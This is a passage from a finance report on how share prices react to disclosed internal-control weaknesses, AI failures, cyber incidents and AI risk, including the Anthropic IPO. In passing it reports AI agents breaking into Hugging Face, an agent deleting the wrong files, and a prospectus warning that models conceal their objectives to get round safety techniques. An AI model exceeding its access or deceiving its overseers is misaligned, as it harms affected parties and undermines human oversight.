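where *b* is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and *a* is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. Some studies simply subtract the return on the market, or on companies of similar size. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a short window, often the three days centred on the announcement, and averages the totals across companies.

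Averaging across companies is essential because a share can easily move 5% in three days for reasons unrelated to the company's controls. If the shares of 330 companies each move by about that much independently, the typical error in the average is about 0.3%, so an average fall of 1.8% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The date when investors first learned of a weakness can be hard to find. Hammersley, Myers and Shakespeare (2008) studied Section 302 disclosures, starting from a trade publication's list of weaknesses. For almost half of the disclosures they examined, the company had revealed the weakness in an earlier filing than the one listed. Companies also tended to release bad news together. Of 64 filings that announced a weakness on Form 8-K, 34 also announced a change of auditor and 13 a restatement. After the researchers excluded disclosures with other important news in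 the same few days, 98 remained.

### How researchers infer the cost of equity

An event study shows how far a price moved, but not whether it moved because investors expected less cash or because they required a higher return. To separate these explanations, researchers try to estimate the required return.

The toy valuation in the first section assumed that payouts never change. If they instead grow at a steady rate *g*, and the company will pay out *D* next year, its value is

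*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*), so that *r* = *D* / *P* + *g*.

If a company will pay out $50 million next year, with payouts growing at 3% a year, and the market values it at $1 billion, its shareholders must require an annual return of 8% (a 5% payout yield plus 3% growth).

Researchers can look up *P*, but they have to estimate the rest, usually from analysts' earnings forecasts. Published studies use more elaborate formulas, but any error in the forecasts still causes an error in *r*. Suppose analysts forecast a payout of $55 million while investors expect only $50 million. The price is still $1 billion, so the calculation gives 8.5%. The company's cost of equity appears 50 basis points higher than it is because its analysts were 10% too optimistic.

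### The conflicting findings

Beneish, Billings and Hodder (2008), in *Internal control weaknesses and information uncertainty*, found an average abnormal return of −1.8% and an abnormal increase in the cost of equity of 68 basis points for 330 companies that made unaudited disclosures under Section 302. For 383 companies that made audited disclosures under Section 404, they found no noticeable effect on either measure. Kim and Park (2009), in *Market uncertainty and disclosure of internal control deficiencies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, report that an earlier study by De Franco, Guan and Lu also found an abnormal return of −1.8% for Section 302 disclosures.

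Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity*, did find an effect in audited reports. Companies with deficiencies had a significantly higher cost of equity than companies without them, after allowing for other risk factors. The researchers also followed companies over time, from the unaudited disclosures made before Section 404 took effect to the auditors' later opinions. When an auditor confirmed a change in a company's controls, such as a repaired weakness, the company's cost of equity then moved by 50 to 150 basis points.

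*Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity* (Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan, 2007) found that, among companies filing their first Section 404 reports, those with weaknesses had a higher implied cost of equity on several measures. The difference disappeared after controlling for basic company characteristics and bias in analysts' forecasts. In an earlier version of the paper, the cost of equity for companies with weaknesses was "marginally higher" even before these controls.

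The statistical controls matter because companies with weak internal controls differ from other companies in many ways. They tend to be younger, smaller, loss-making and spread across more lines of business, according to the SEC's economic analysis for a 2020 rule on audit exemptions. They are also more likely to be restructuring or making acquisitions. Shareholders would probably require a higher return from such a company even if its bookkeeping were perfect. Analysts' forecasts are also less accurate for companies with ineffective internal controls, and if the errors lean towards optimism, they produce the kind of false gap in the $55 million example.

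However, a study can adjust for too much. If weak controls lead managers to make bad decisions that lose the company money, a study that compares only equally unprofitable companies removes part of the harm it is meant to measure. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following the same companies over time, which also cancels out any constant bias in a company's forecasts. The SEC therefore considers changes over time more reliable than comparisons between companies at one date.

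But in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) note that companies that repair their controls also tend to change managers and directors and appoint better-qualified finance chiefs. Some of the fall in the cost of equity after a repair may therefore be due to the new management. Both studies could be right about what they measured. The type of company may explain most of the average gap between companies in 2004 and 2005, while a change in controls, along with whatever caused it, may also have altered the return shareholders required.

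In theory, there is also reason to doubt a large effect, because shareholders can avoid most of the risk from one company's bookkeeping by owning many companies. Kim and Park describe a model by Easley and O'Hara in which poor public information still raises the cost of equity, because ordinary investors want compensation for trading against people who know more. Lambert and colleagues replied that investors can diversify much of this risk away, and that information matters through its effect on how a company's cash flows appear to move with those of other companies. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that the share prices of companies with deficiencies fluctuated more for reasons specific to the company, and that these companies also had higher systematic risk (the tendency to rise and fall with the market), which diversification can't remove.

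### What a fall of 1.8% implies

The two main results differ about fivefold when converted into the same units, though they look similar in size. In the example above, the company is worth $1 billion when shareholders require an 8% return. If they permanently require 8.5%, its value falls by roughly 9%, to $50 million / 0.055, or about $909 million. A fall of 1.8%, to $982 million, corresponds to a permanent rise in the required return of only about 9 basis points.

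Beneish and colleagues' two figures for Section 302 disclosures are hard to reconcile using this calculation. A permanent rise of 68 basis points in the cost of equity would cut the example company's value by 12%, but prices fell by only 1.8% on average, and some of that fall presumably came from lower expected cash flows.

The figures fit much better if shareholders expect the problem to be temporary. The table shows how much value the example company loses if its required return rises and later falls back to 8%, with no change in its payouts.

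| Rise in required return | For one year | For three years | Permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 basis points | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 50 basis points | 0.5% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| 68 basis points | 0.6% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| 150 basis points | 1.4% | 3.9% | 23.1% |

A fall of 1.8% is about what one would expect if shareholders required an extra 68 basis points of return a year for three years. Three years is a plausible guess at how long a weakness lasts. A study that the SEC cites found that of 83 larger companies that disclosed a material weakness in 2008, 64 (77%) reported none in 2009. Among smaller companies exempt from the auditor's opinion, 49 of 160 (31%) reported none.

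If shareholders charge the extra 68 basis points until a company repairs its weakness, and expect repairs to continue at those yearly rates, share prices should fall on the announcement by about 0.8% for the larger companies and about 1.9% for the smaller ones. Beneish and colleagues found falls of 1.10% for larger companies and 4.22% for smaller ones. The estimate is reasonably close for the larger companies. Shares in the smaller ones fell much further than a temporary charge can explain, so investors probably also cut their forecasts of those companies' earnings.

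The risk of fraud gives another rough check on the size of the effect. The SEC cites a study by Donelson, Ege and McInnis in which companies with a material weakness were 1.24 percentage points more likely to have a fraud come to light within three years, compared with an average rate of 1.6%. It also cites research in which companies lost a total of 38% of their market value when their financial misrepresentation became public. Multiplying 1.24% by 38% gives an expected loss of about 0.5% of market value. Shareholders also bear the cost of repairs and of errors that fall short of fraud, so a fall of 1.8% looks sensible, though a fall of 9% would be much harder to justify.

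Professional investors seem to see weaknesses partly this way. In a survey of investment fund analysts, also cited in the SEC's analysis, 60% said a material weakness was definitely a red flag that managers might be misrepresenting results.

### What investors already knew

Disclosing a weakness had less effect where investors probably already suspected one. According to the SEC, Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that the cost of equity rose by about 50 basis points when a company with the typical characteristics of weak controls disclosed a weakness, and by about 125 basis points when a company without those characteristics did.

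A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose shareholders charge a company an extra 150 basis points when they are certain it has a weakness, and scale that charge by the probability when they only suspect one. If they see a two-thirds chance of a weakness at a struggling company, they already charge it 100, and disclosure adds 50. If they see a one-in-six chance at a healthy-looking company, they already charge it 25, and disclosure adds 125.

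If the auditor finds nothing wrong at either company and shareholders fully believe the result, the struggling company saves 100 basis points and the healthy-looking one saves 25. The evidence also shows that the companies that gained most from a clean opinion were those that looked likely to have a weakness. This is encouraging for independent assurance of AI oversight. It suggests that a company with good oversight that looks risky, such as a small developer whose agents handle customers' money, would have a real reason to buy assurance, while a company that investors already trust would gain little from it.

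The audited Section 404 reports may also have had so little effect because investors had anticipated their contents. Section 302 had been in force since August 2002, more than two years before auditors began giving opinions on controls. *Financial Reporting Quality, Structural Problems and the Informativeness of Mandated Disclosures* (2013) finds that little new information about companies' structural problems emerged around the date of the mandatory disclosure, and attributes the muted price reaction to this. *The Benefits of Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses*, a 2020 study of Taiwanese banks, cites similar work by Li and colleagues, who found that share values reflected the weakness before the company disclosed it.

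Only 27% of companies had disclosed their control problems in quarterly reports before the annual Section 404 report, according to a finding cited in Weinberger's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Meeting Analyst Earnings Expectations on the Market Response*. Investors would have had to infer the rest, but they had plenty of information to do so. Losses, late filings, past restatements and a lack of large institutional shareholders partly predict which companies auditors will fault.

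*Investor reactions to disclosures of material internal control weaknesses* examined 342 companies that first reported a Section 404 weakness between 2005 and 2007, and found that their shares rose, but only where managers had already reported the weakness and the auditor agreed with them. Investors in those companies may have been relieved that the auditor found nothing worse. The study compared averages without controlling for several company characteristics at once, so I don't put much weight on the rise itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an adverse audit report is always bad news.

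### Whether the effect has lasted

Most of this evidence comes from the first few years of the rules, when a reported weakness was a novelty. In its 2020 analysis, the SEC still took its cost-of-equity figures from a 2009 study by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the literature a decade after the Act and concluded that weakness reports were informative and that investors reacted negatively to them. They also pointed out that showing a reaction falls far short of measuring the value of the benefits.

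Weinberger tested share price reactions more recently, using disclosures over 15 years. New weaknesses disclosed under Section 404 still drew a negative reaction, but repeated ones did not. For Section 302 disclosures, neither new nor repeated weaknesses had a significant effect. This is nearly the reverse of what Beneish and colleagues found. One reason may be that Weinberger's sample consists of companies that analysts follow, which are mostly larger, and Beneish and colleagues found the weakest reaction among larger companies. Section 302 certifications had also become routine by then.

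Earnings mattered more than novelty. Shares in companies that had missed analysts' earnings forecasts did 1.7 percentage points worse on the day of a Section 404 weakness disclosure than shares in those that had met or beaten them. For Section 302 weaknesses, the gap was 2.1 points. Shares in companies that had met their forecasts rose. Part of the gap may be a delayed reaction to the earnings, which companies usually announce shortly before they file the full report. But investors also seem to forgive weak controls when a company earns what they expected.

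If shareholders treat AI oversight the same way, market discipline will be weakest at fast-growing companies whose agents bring in revenue, even though those companies may be giving their agents more access every month.

The lack of reaction to repeated weaknesses applies to most disclosures, since about three-quarters of managers' adverse reports in 2025 were repeats. Investors may still be penalizing those companies. If a company's share price fell when it first disclosed the weakness and stayed lower, an event study of the second report would find nothing. Gordon and Wilford, who studied companies with weaknesses in several consecutive years, did find a link to the cost of equity. But after the initial fall, the share price gives the company no new incentive to fix the weakness.

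### What made a weakness informative

Shares fell much further when the disclosed weakness was severe. Among the 98 disclosures without other news in Hammersley, Myers and Shakespeare's study, the average fall was 1.18% over three days. For the 41 that were material weaknesses, it was 2.54%. The average for the other 57 was therefore only about 0.2%, so investors barely reacted to the less serious deficiencies. Prices also depended on whether managers still called their controls effective and on how easily an auditor could check the area concerned. The studies Weinberger reviews found that weaknesses affecting a whole company created more uncertainty than errors confined to one account.

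Shareholders reacted worse to vague disclosures than to specific ones. In November 2004, for example, Aclara Biosciences reported deficiencies in the "documentation, design and effectiveness" of its controls without saying which accounts they affected or how serious they were. Two months earlier, ActivCard had explained that it had not followed a systematic process for closing its quarterly accounts, and that it was moving its finance staff from Canada to California. A reader could work out what had gone wrong at ActivCard and roughly what it would take to fix. Most companies' warnings about AI are closer to Aclara's, so shareholders have to guess how to price them.

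Kim and Park propose a reason why detail helps. Weak controls lower a company's expected cash flows, because repairs cost money, but disclosing them can either raise or lower investors' uncertainty about what the company is worth. They measured uncertainty by how much a share's daily returns varied, and found that prices fell less when the disclosure reduced that uncertainty. The effect was stronger when a company volunteered a minor deficiency that it did not have to disclose, especially if investors already had reason to be suspicious. For example, Intelligroup, an information technology company, announced on September 24, 2004 that it would restate its accounts, and a week later it voluntarily disclosed a minor control weakness. The variability of its returns fell by about 10% and its abnormal return was positive.

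The evidence that disclosure benefits companies is mixed. Kim and Park also found that voluntary disclosures tended to reduce uncertainty, but this result disappeared when they allowed for the possibility that returns and uncertainty influence each other. *Investor reactions to restatements conditional on disclosure of internal control weaknesses* found negative returns around restatements even at companies that had disclosed the underlying weakness in good time. The study's explanation is that an error after a warning is stronger evidence that the controls don't work. These share-price reactions parallel the heavier penalties that Rice, Weber and Wu found.

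Investors learned most from disclosures by small companies, which have fewer analysts and fewer large shareholders watching them. Beneish and colleagues attribute the 4.22% fall at such companies to greater prior uncertainty about them. Yet their shareholders did not necessarily want more scrutiny. When regulators postponed the Section 404 deadline for small companies, shares in those companies rose, according to research by Iliev that Coates and Srinivasan review. Investors can use the information in an audit and still think the audit costs their company more than it is worth, particularly if some of the benefit goes to people deciding whether to invest in other companies.

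Shareholders' reactions also depended on the auditor. Beneish and colleagues found that a high-quality auditor softened the reaction to a Section 302 disclosure. In 2007 the PCAOB sanctioned Deloitte, one of the largest audit firms, over a failed audit three years earlier, and revealed problems with its quality control. Coates and Srinivasan report that shares in Deloitte's clients had an average abnormal return of −0.83% over three days, although the announcement contained no new finding about most of those companies' own accounts. Shareholders had apparently placed some value on the auditor's reliability, and lowered it after the announcement. An AI developer that paid for assurance from a firm with no track record, or one that nobody inspects, could not count on shareholders to value that assurance as much.

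## How shareholders have priced AI failures and AI risk so far

Companies do not have to report deficiencies in their AI oversight, so researchers cannot repeat for AI the studies they did of financial controls. Instead, they have looked at how share prices moved after AI accidents, and at whether investors marked down companies that seemed likely to handle AI badly. In one study, investors marked such companies down by about 4% relative to the best-rated ones, but the ratings predate most companies' AI agents. The evidence from accidents is thin. Cyberattacks have been studied far more and seem to cost shareholders around 1% on average, but even that figure is disputed.

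### A model of rare, large losses

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, start from a model in which AI makes a company more productive but exposes it to an occasional large loss, such as a data breach or a discrimination lawsuit. The probability of that loss is

*p* = *p*₀ + *ηz*(1 − *s*)².

Here *z* is how heavily the company uses AI and *s* is how well it manages the risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Every company bears the basic risk *p*₀, and *η* sets how much AI can add to it. The model leaves both values open. If, for illustration, *p*₀ is 0.01 and *η* is 0.04, the probabilities are:

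| | Poor management (*s* = 0.2) | Middling (*s* = 0.5) | Good (*s* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use (*z* = 1) | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Light AI use (*z* = 0.2) | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Going from poor to good management removes two-thirds of the risk at the heavy user but only about a third at the light one. The first half of the improvement also helps more than the second, because of the square. This assumption is reasonable if a company closes the worst gaps in its oversight first.

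Poor management also makes the loss bigger when it comes. Suppose it averages $600 million at the poorly managed heavy user and $300 million at the well-managed one. The expected losses are then about $21 million and $3.5 million. The company's value is

*V* = (*π* − *pL*) / (*r* + *λ*),

where *π* is the cash it generates without accidents, *L* is the average loss, *r* is the ordinary required return, and *λ* is an extra return for bearing tail risk. Ceccarelli and Wang make *λ* proportional to *pL*², since investors particularly dislike large losses. In the example, *λ* is about 12 times as high at the poorly managed company, although its expected loss is only six times as high.

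The weak point is *λ*, because shareholders can diversify away an accident that hits one company. They have little reason to demand extra return for that risk unless accidents come in clusters.

### What happened after ChatGPT's release

Ceccarelli and Wang reason that the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 made investors take both the benefits and the dangers of AI more seriously. If the model is right, shares in badly managed companies should then have done worse than shares in well-managed ones, especially among companies heavily exposed to AI.

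Nobody can observe *s* directly, so the researchers substituted MSCI's ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The ratings dated from October 2022 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have influenced them. A company counted as highly exposed to AI if it was above the median on three measures: growth in the share of its staff with AI skills, how much of its staff's work generative AI could do, and how much usable data it held. About 17% of companies qualified. The researchers excluded technology companies, so the results concern businesses that use AI, not those that develop it.

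From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth of companies had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about 1.0% for the best-rated fifth. After allowing for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics, the worst-rated fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth. Differences among the other four groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Investors seem to have punished bad ratings without rewarding good ones, as the squared term predicts. The penalty for being in the worst-rated fifth was 4.8 percentage points larger at companies highly exposed to AI than at other companies, where there was no clear penalty.

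There was no clear link between ratings and returns in the three days around ChatGPT's release. One emerged only over the following two weeks, perhaps because investors needed that long to see what ChatGPT could do. But other news is more likely to affect returns over a longer window, and this one ended on December 14, the day the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. To explain the link, such news would have had to hurt badly rated companies with high AI exposure in particular, which is possible but would be more of a coincidence.

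### Lower profits or a higher required return

Ceccarelli and Wang found no sign that analysts cut their earnings forecasts for badly rated companies over the next three months, whether the forecasts were for one year, five years or the long term. They infer that shareholders raised the return they required, rather than expecting AI accidents to reduce profits. The inference is weaker than it looks, because analysts usually forecast a normal year. An extra 2% chance of a $600 million loss should reduce expected profits by $12 million, but few analysts would include that in a forecast.

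Option prices give more direct evidence. A put option lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current one, the option pays off only when the share collapses, so its cost relative to other puts shows how much investors will pay to insure against a collapse. Around ChatGPT's release, this relative cost rose more for badly rated companies, though the result for the overall rating was only marginally significant. The price of protection against large falls, relative to the price of betting on large gains, also rose more for these companies.

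But neither measure moved noticeably more at companies highly exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang point out that the sample was smaller and the data noisier. They also argue that investors may have become more worried about disasters at all badly managed companies, while only the heavy AI users stood to lose much value. This is possible, but without a link to AI exposure, the option prices might just as well reflect some other worry investors had in December 2022.

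Ceccarelli and Wang then followed the shares through 2023 and 2024. If shareholders required a higher return from badly rated companies, those companies' shares should have returned more in the absence of further scares. Among the 211 companies highly exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated fifth and bet against the best-rated fifth gained about 55% over the two years. The same strategy gained about 16% among less exposed companies. After adjustment for common factors, the first portfolio earned about 0.08% extra a day and the second almost nothing extra.

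The portfolio's gain of 0.08% a day is about 20% a year, which is far too much to be compensation for AI risk. If shareholders had suddenly required an extra 20% a year for two years, shares in the worse-rated companies should have fallen by more than a quarter at the outset. They fell by 4 or 5 points relative to better-rated companies, which is enough to provide an extra return of about 2% a year. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, quite possibly luck, since the portfolio held only about 40 companies on each side. Ceccarelli and Wang do not claim to have found a new priced risk factor, because their *t*-statistics of 2.1 to 2.3 fall short of the threshold of 3 that they take from earlier research.

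They also tested the market's response to the dismissal of Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board removed as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and who returned within five days. The news contained no information about AI's productivity, but press reports linked the dismissal to disagreements over safety. Shares in the worst-rated companies again did worse, trailing the middle fifth by 0.8 points, and the link between ratings and returns was again stronger where AI exposure was high.

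Finding the same result with a different event makes coincidence less likely. Still, it's not obvious why a dispute on OpenAI's board would change anyone's opinion of how an insurer or a retailer protects its customers' data. Some shareholders may instead have worried that a company dependent on OpenAI's models was about to lose its supplier.

### Whether ESG ratings measure AI oversight

A rating from October 2022 cannot reflect the permissions of an AI agent that a company deployed in 2025. At best it measures something more general, such as whether managers tend to notice problems before they become expensive. There is some evidence that it does, because companies with better ratings were less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in 2023 and 2024. The likelihood was about one percentage point lower for each standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) of improvement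 in the rating.

Ceccarelli and Wang suggest that AI oversight would belong under governance, but governance scores had no clear relationship with returns after ChatGPT's release. The ratings' effect on returns came from the social scores, largely from the privacy and data security component. A score one standard deviation higher on that component was associated with 2.2 points more return, but only 576 companies had that score.

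MSCI also scores a company's exposure to privacy problems separately from how well it manages them. A one-point difference in the exposure score moved share prices almost three times as much as a one-point difference in the management score. Investors were therefore reacting partly to a company's line of business, since a hospital chain that holds millions of patient records is highly exposed however careful it is. An auditor of AI oversight could tell investors only how well a company manages its risks.

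Rating firms also disagree with one another. S&P's ratings produced a similar result to MSCI's, but Sustainalytics' ratings had no clear link to returns until Ceccarelli and Wang used the other firms' ratings to correct for noise.

Even so, investors apparently used something like these ratings to distinguish between companies, although the ratings had no legal backing and no examiner had tested any controls. If investors can use ratings so loosely related to AI, an examination of the oversight itself should be more useful to them.

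### Whether news about AI risk affects returns

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors demand compensation for AI risk, using a method that doesn't require anyone to rate companies. Some shares tend to rise when newspapers carry a lot of a certain kind of AI news, and others tend to fall. If that news reflects a risk investors cannot diversify away, shares that move with it should earn a different average return from shares that don't.

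Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025. Such articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen used a statistical model to sort them into recurring topics, then matched the topics to the seven broad domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, the catalogue that Allmendinger and colleagues used for incidents. Four domains had enough coverage for a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen estimated how sensitive each share was to unexpected changes in each measure, and compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

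Only the misinformation measure had a reliable effect on returns. After adjustment for common factors, the shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, or 6% to 7% a year. The estimated price of this risk was also positive and significant in all 30 versions of a second test. Shen concludes that the measure tracks how clear AI policy is, rather than misinformation, after reading the articles behind its largest peaks. These were mostly about regulation, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. The most sensitive shares do badly when policy becomes less clear, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

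The articles yielded no usable measure of AI system failures, the domain closest to poor oversight, so Shen could not test whether shareholders demand higher returns for bearing that risk. Shen had not expected them to, since most failures still affect a single system and its users, and investors can diversify such risks away. This might change as AI spreads into critical infrastructure. The data also stop in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

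Shen found no reliable price for privacy, which seems to conflict with Ceccarelli and Wang's finding that privacy was the most important rating. The studies could both be right if shareholders marked companies down once, when they first thought about AI and privacy, but did not require a continuing return for exposure to privacy news. Shen also suggests that AI privacy news may overlap with ordinary cyber risk, which share prices already reflect.

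### Share prices after AI failures

A failure is easier to connect with oversight than a rating or a newspaper topic is. Song, Deng and Wang studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies in *Are companies better off with AI?* (2024) and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, as they did with financial weaknesses. Recent failures drew stronger reactions than older ones.

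The effect on share price also depended on the type of failure. Inaccurate results hurt it most, followed by safety problems, privacy violations, and unfair treatment. The ranking roughly follows how much of the damage the company can expect to bear. A company whose AI gives wrong answers will lose customers, but when its AI treats people unfairly, much of the harm falls on people who may never find out, let alone sue. This suggests that shareholders would penalize weak oversight more when an agent might wreck the company's own orders than when it might harm strangers.

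In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found an average abnormal return of −21.04%, roughly twelve times the fall that Beneish and colleagues measured for unaudited control weaknesses. But they studied only five companies, so one large fall could account for most of the average. For example, four falls of 5% and one of 85% would average 21%.

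Even without one extreme case, we can infer very little about the next company from five results. Suppose the five returns had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −46% to +4%, so the true average effect could be very large or zero. The companies with incidents also had weaker operating cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other financial companies. AI failures may have caused some of that, but a struggling bank may also be more likely to deploy a system badly, and its shares may be falling for other reasons.

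The same study found that incidents reduced the market value of the wider financial industry by 0.13% over three days. If this small effect is real, investors treat one bank's AI failure as news about other banks. With good information about each bank's oversight, they could have marked down only the banks with similar gaps.

Both studies include only failures that became public. If a company catches its agent deleting the wrong files and quietly restores them, that failure is not in the sample, so the average reaction to a known failure probably overstates the cost of a typical one.

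### Cyber incidents as a precedent

Cyber incidents are the closest precedent with a long record. Like AI failures, they often begin with a gap in access controls or monitoring that outsiders could not see, and customers often bear part of the damage. Researchers have studied how cyber incidents affect share prices for more than twenty years, but they still disagree about the size of the effect.

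*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 cyberattacks on listed US companies between 2012 and 2022. Companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day the news came out and $619 million over three days. The losses were larger when the attack was severe and when outlets such as the *Financial Times* or CNN covered it. Much of the penalty may therefore depend on how newsworthy an incident is.

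Share prices fell more after a company's first attack than after later ones, much as new control weaknesses moved prices more than repeated ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think this is because companies change their policies and managers after the first attack, which restores some confidence. Investors may also have already lowered their valuation of the company because they expected more attacks.

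Share prices fell further after a breach at companies with stronger data privacy systems. This is compatible with Ceccarelli and Wang's finding, though it seems to be the opposite, because a good reputation supports the share price until a breach removes some of that support. A company with a clean assurance report on its AI agents could likewise see a larger fall after an accident. However, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite research by Kamiya and colleagues (2021) in which prices fell less at companies whose boards had managed risk actively.

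In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues doubt that the average effect is reliable. They filtered 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies and found an average abnormal return of about −0.8% over three days, close to the −0.77% that Kamiya and colleagues had found. Most of the estimates were statistically significant by the usual tests, but none were after two corrections.

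One correction allows for the fact that a share swings more than usual around bad news, so the quiet months beforehand make the estimate look more precise than it is. The other allows for companies' returns moving together. If *n* returns have an average correlation of *ρ*, the typical error in their average is

√(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

times as large as it would be if they were independent. The correlation in these data was only 0.012, which sounds negligible, but with 126 returns it would make the error about 1.6 times as large.

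That second correction may be too harsh, because it matters most when many companies have their event on the same day, and these incidents were spread over ten years. The estimate is still −0.8%, about where earlier studies had put it, though there is less reason to be confident that it isn't due to chance. The average cyber incident probably costs shareholders less than 1%, but a couple of hundred incidents are too few to be sure. Researchers have even fewer AI failures to study, and those failures are more varied.

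Data breaches were the exception, costing companies about 1.3% of their market value, and the result remained at least marginally significant. Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven types of incident, so one might have stood out by chance, but other researchers had already found larger losses when attackers reached confidential data. Ransomware, which locks up a company's own systems, had no detectable effect. The average loss per breach was $1.9 billion but the median was only $105 million, because even a small percentage loss at a giant company is large enough in dollars to raise the average. The same caution applies to Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's $309 million figure.

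Shareholders may also price cyber risk before any attack. Maréchal and colleagues cite four studies, including one by Florackis and colleagues (2023), which all found that share returns reflect this risk to some extent. If so, the fall in a company's share price on the day of an attack doesn't include whatever investors had already taken off for the risk. This gives some hope for AI too, because an agent that leaks customer records causes a data breach, and investors who already price that risk don't need a new theory of AI to take it into account. They would still need to know which companies have agents that could leak records.

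Disclosure may help with that. Another study that Maréchal and colleagues review, Gordon, Loeb and Sohail (2010), compared 1,641 companies that voluntarily disclosed security information with 19,266 that did not. The companies that disclosed were worth more, and their shares had a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, a sign that traders were less afraid of dealing with someone better informed. Companies with good security presumably had more to disclose, so disclosure itself may not have caused all the difference.

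### OpenAI's listed shareholders

OpenAI had no listed shares when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there is no abnormal return to measure. The share prices of listed companies that own part of OpenAI, such as Microsoft or SoftBank, would reveal almost nothing about how investors priced the break-in.

Suppose the incident cut OpenAI's value by 2%, about the effect of a disclosed control weakness. If a company's stake in OpenAI makes up 5% of the company's market value, its shares should fall by 0.1%. If the stake makes up 30%, they should fall by 0.6%. Large technology shares often move by more than 0.6% on a day with no news. OpenAI would have had to lose almost 7% of its value to push the second company's shares down by 2%.

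It is also hard to choose which day's share prices to examine, because the news came out in stages between July 16 and August 26. Many large companies report quarterly earnings in late July, which could also move their shares. And a listed shareholder in OpenAI may have its own AI business, which could gain customers from OpenAI's embarrassment or lose them if customers become nervous about agents in general. A rise or fall in its shares therefore would not show how investors judged OpenAI's oversight.

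Private buyers of OpenAI's shares could have asked for a lower price, but they may not have had the bargaining power. In November, Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). In such a market, an investor who complains about oversight can easily lose their place to one who doesn't. OpenAI plans to list in 2027. By then buyers will have known about the July incident for months, so the offering price will already reflect their view of it, and that effect will be hard to separate from everything else that influences the price.

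### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, has already listed its shares. It released the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Of the prospectus's 335 pages, 93 described risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in these filings.

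Some of the warnings in Anthropic's S-1 were less common. One, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, was that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Others dealt directly with oversight. The company said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company could introduce flaws into its systems or future models. It also said that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It added that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

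Investors bought the shares anyway, at $83 each, above Anthropic's planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion with all potential shares included, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). In May, private investors had valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offering price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

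A high price can include a large deduction for risk, so it doesn't show that investors ignored the 93 pages. Suppose shareholders require a return of 10% a year from a company like Anthropic and expect its payouts to grow at 6%. By the formula in the previous section, *D* / (*r* − *g*), the shares are worth 25 times next year's payout. If there is also a 1% chance each year of an accident that wipes the company out, shareholders need roughly one extra percentage point of return, and the shares are worth only 20 times the payout, a fifth less. Investors who made that deduction and arrived at $1.5 trillion would have valued the same company at nearly $1.9 trillion without the risk. Nobody can observe what the price would be without the risk, so a price of $1.5 trillion is compatible with a deduction of a fifth or with none.

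The price rises are no better as evidence. The prospectus would have surprised few prospective buyers, because Anthropic had talked about these dangers for years and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The move from $78 to $83 reflected demand for the shares, and the 17% gain was the gap between the offering price and what traders would pay the next day. Companies and their banks often set offering prices a little low so that the shares sell. Investors who bought at the opening price were down 13% by the close, and it would be just as wrong to blame the risk factors for that loss.

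Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, an opinion column written before the prospectus appeared, made fun of the problem of pricing extinction risk by drafting its own risk factors. That risk gives investors little reason to prefer other shares to Anthropic's, even if they take it completely seriously. If AI destroyed civilization, shares in a supermarket would be worthless too. But the risk of a smaller disaster that ruined Anthropic and left the supermarket standing ought to affect Anthropic's share price.

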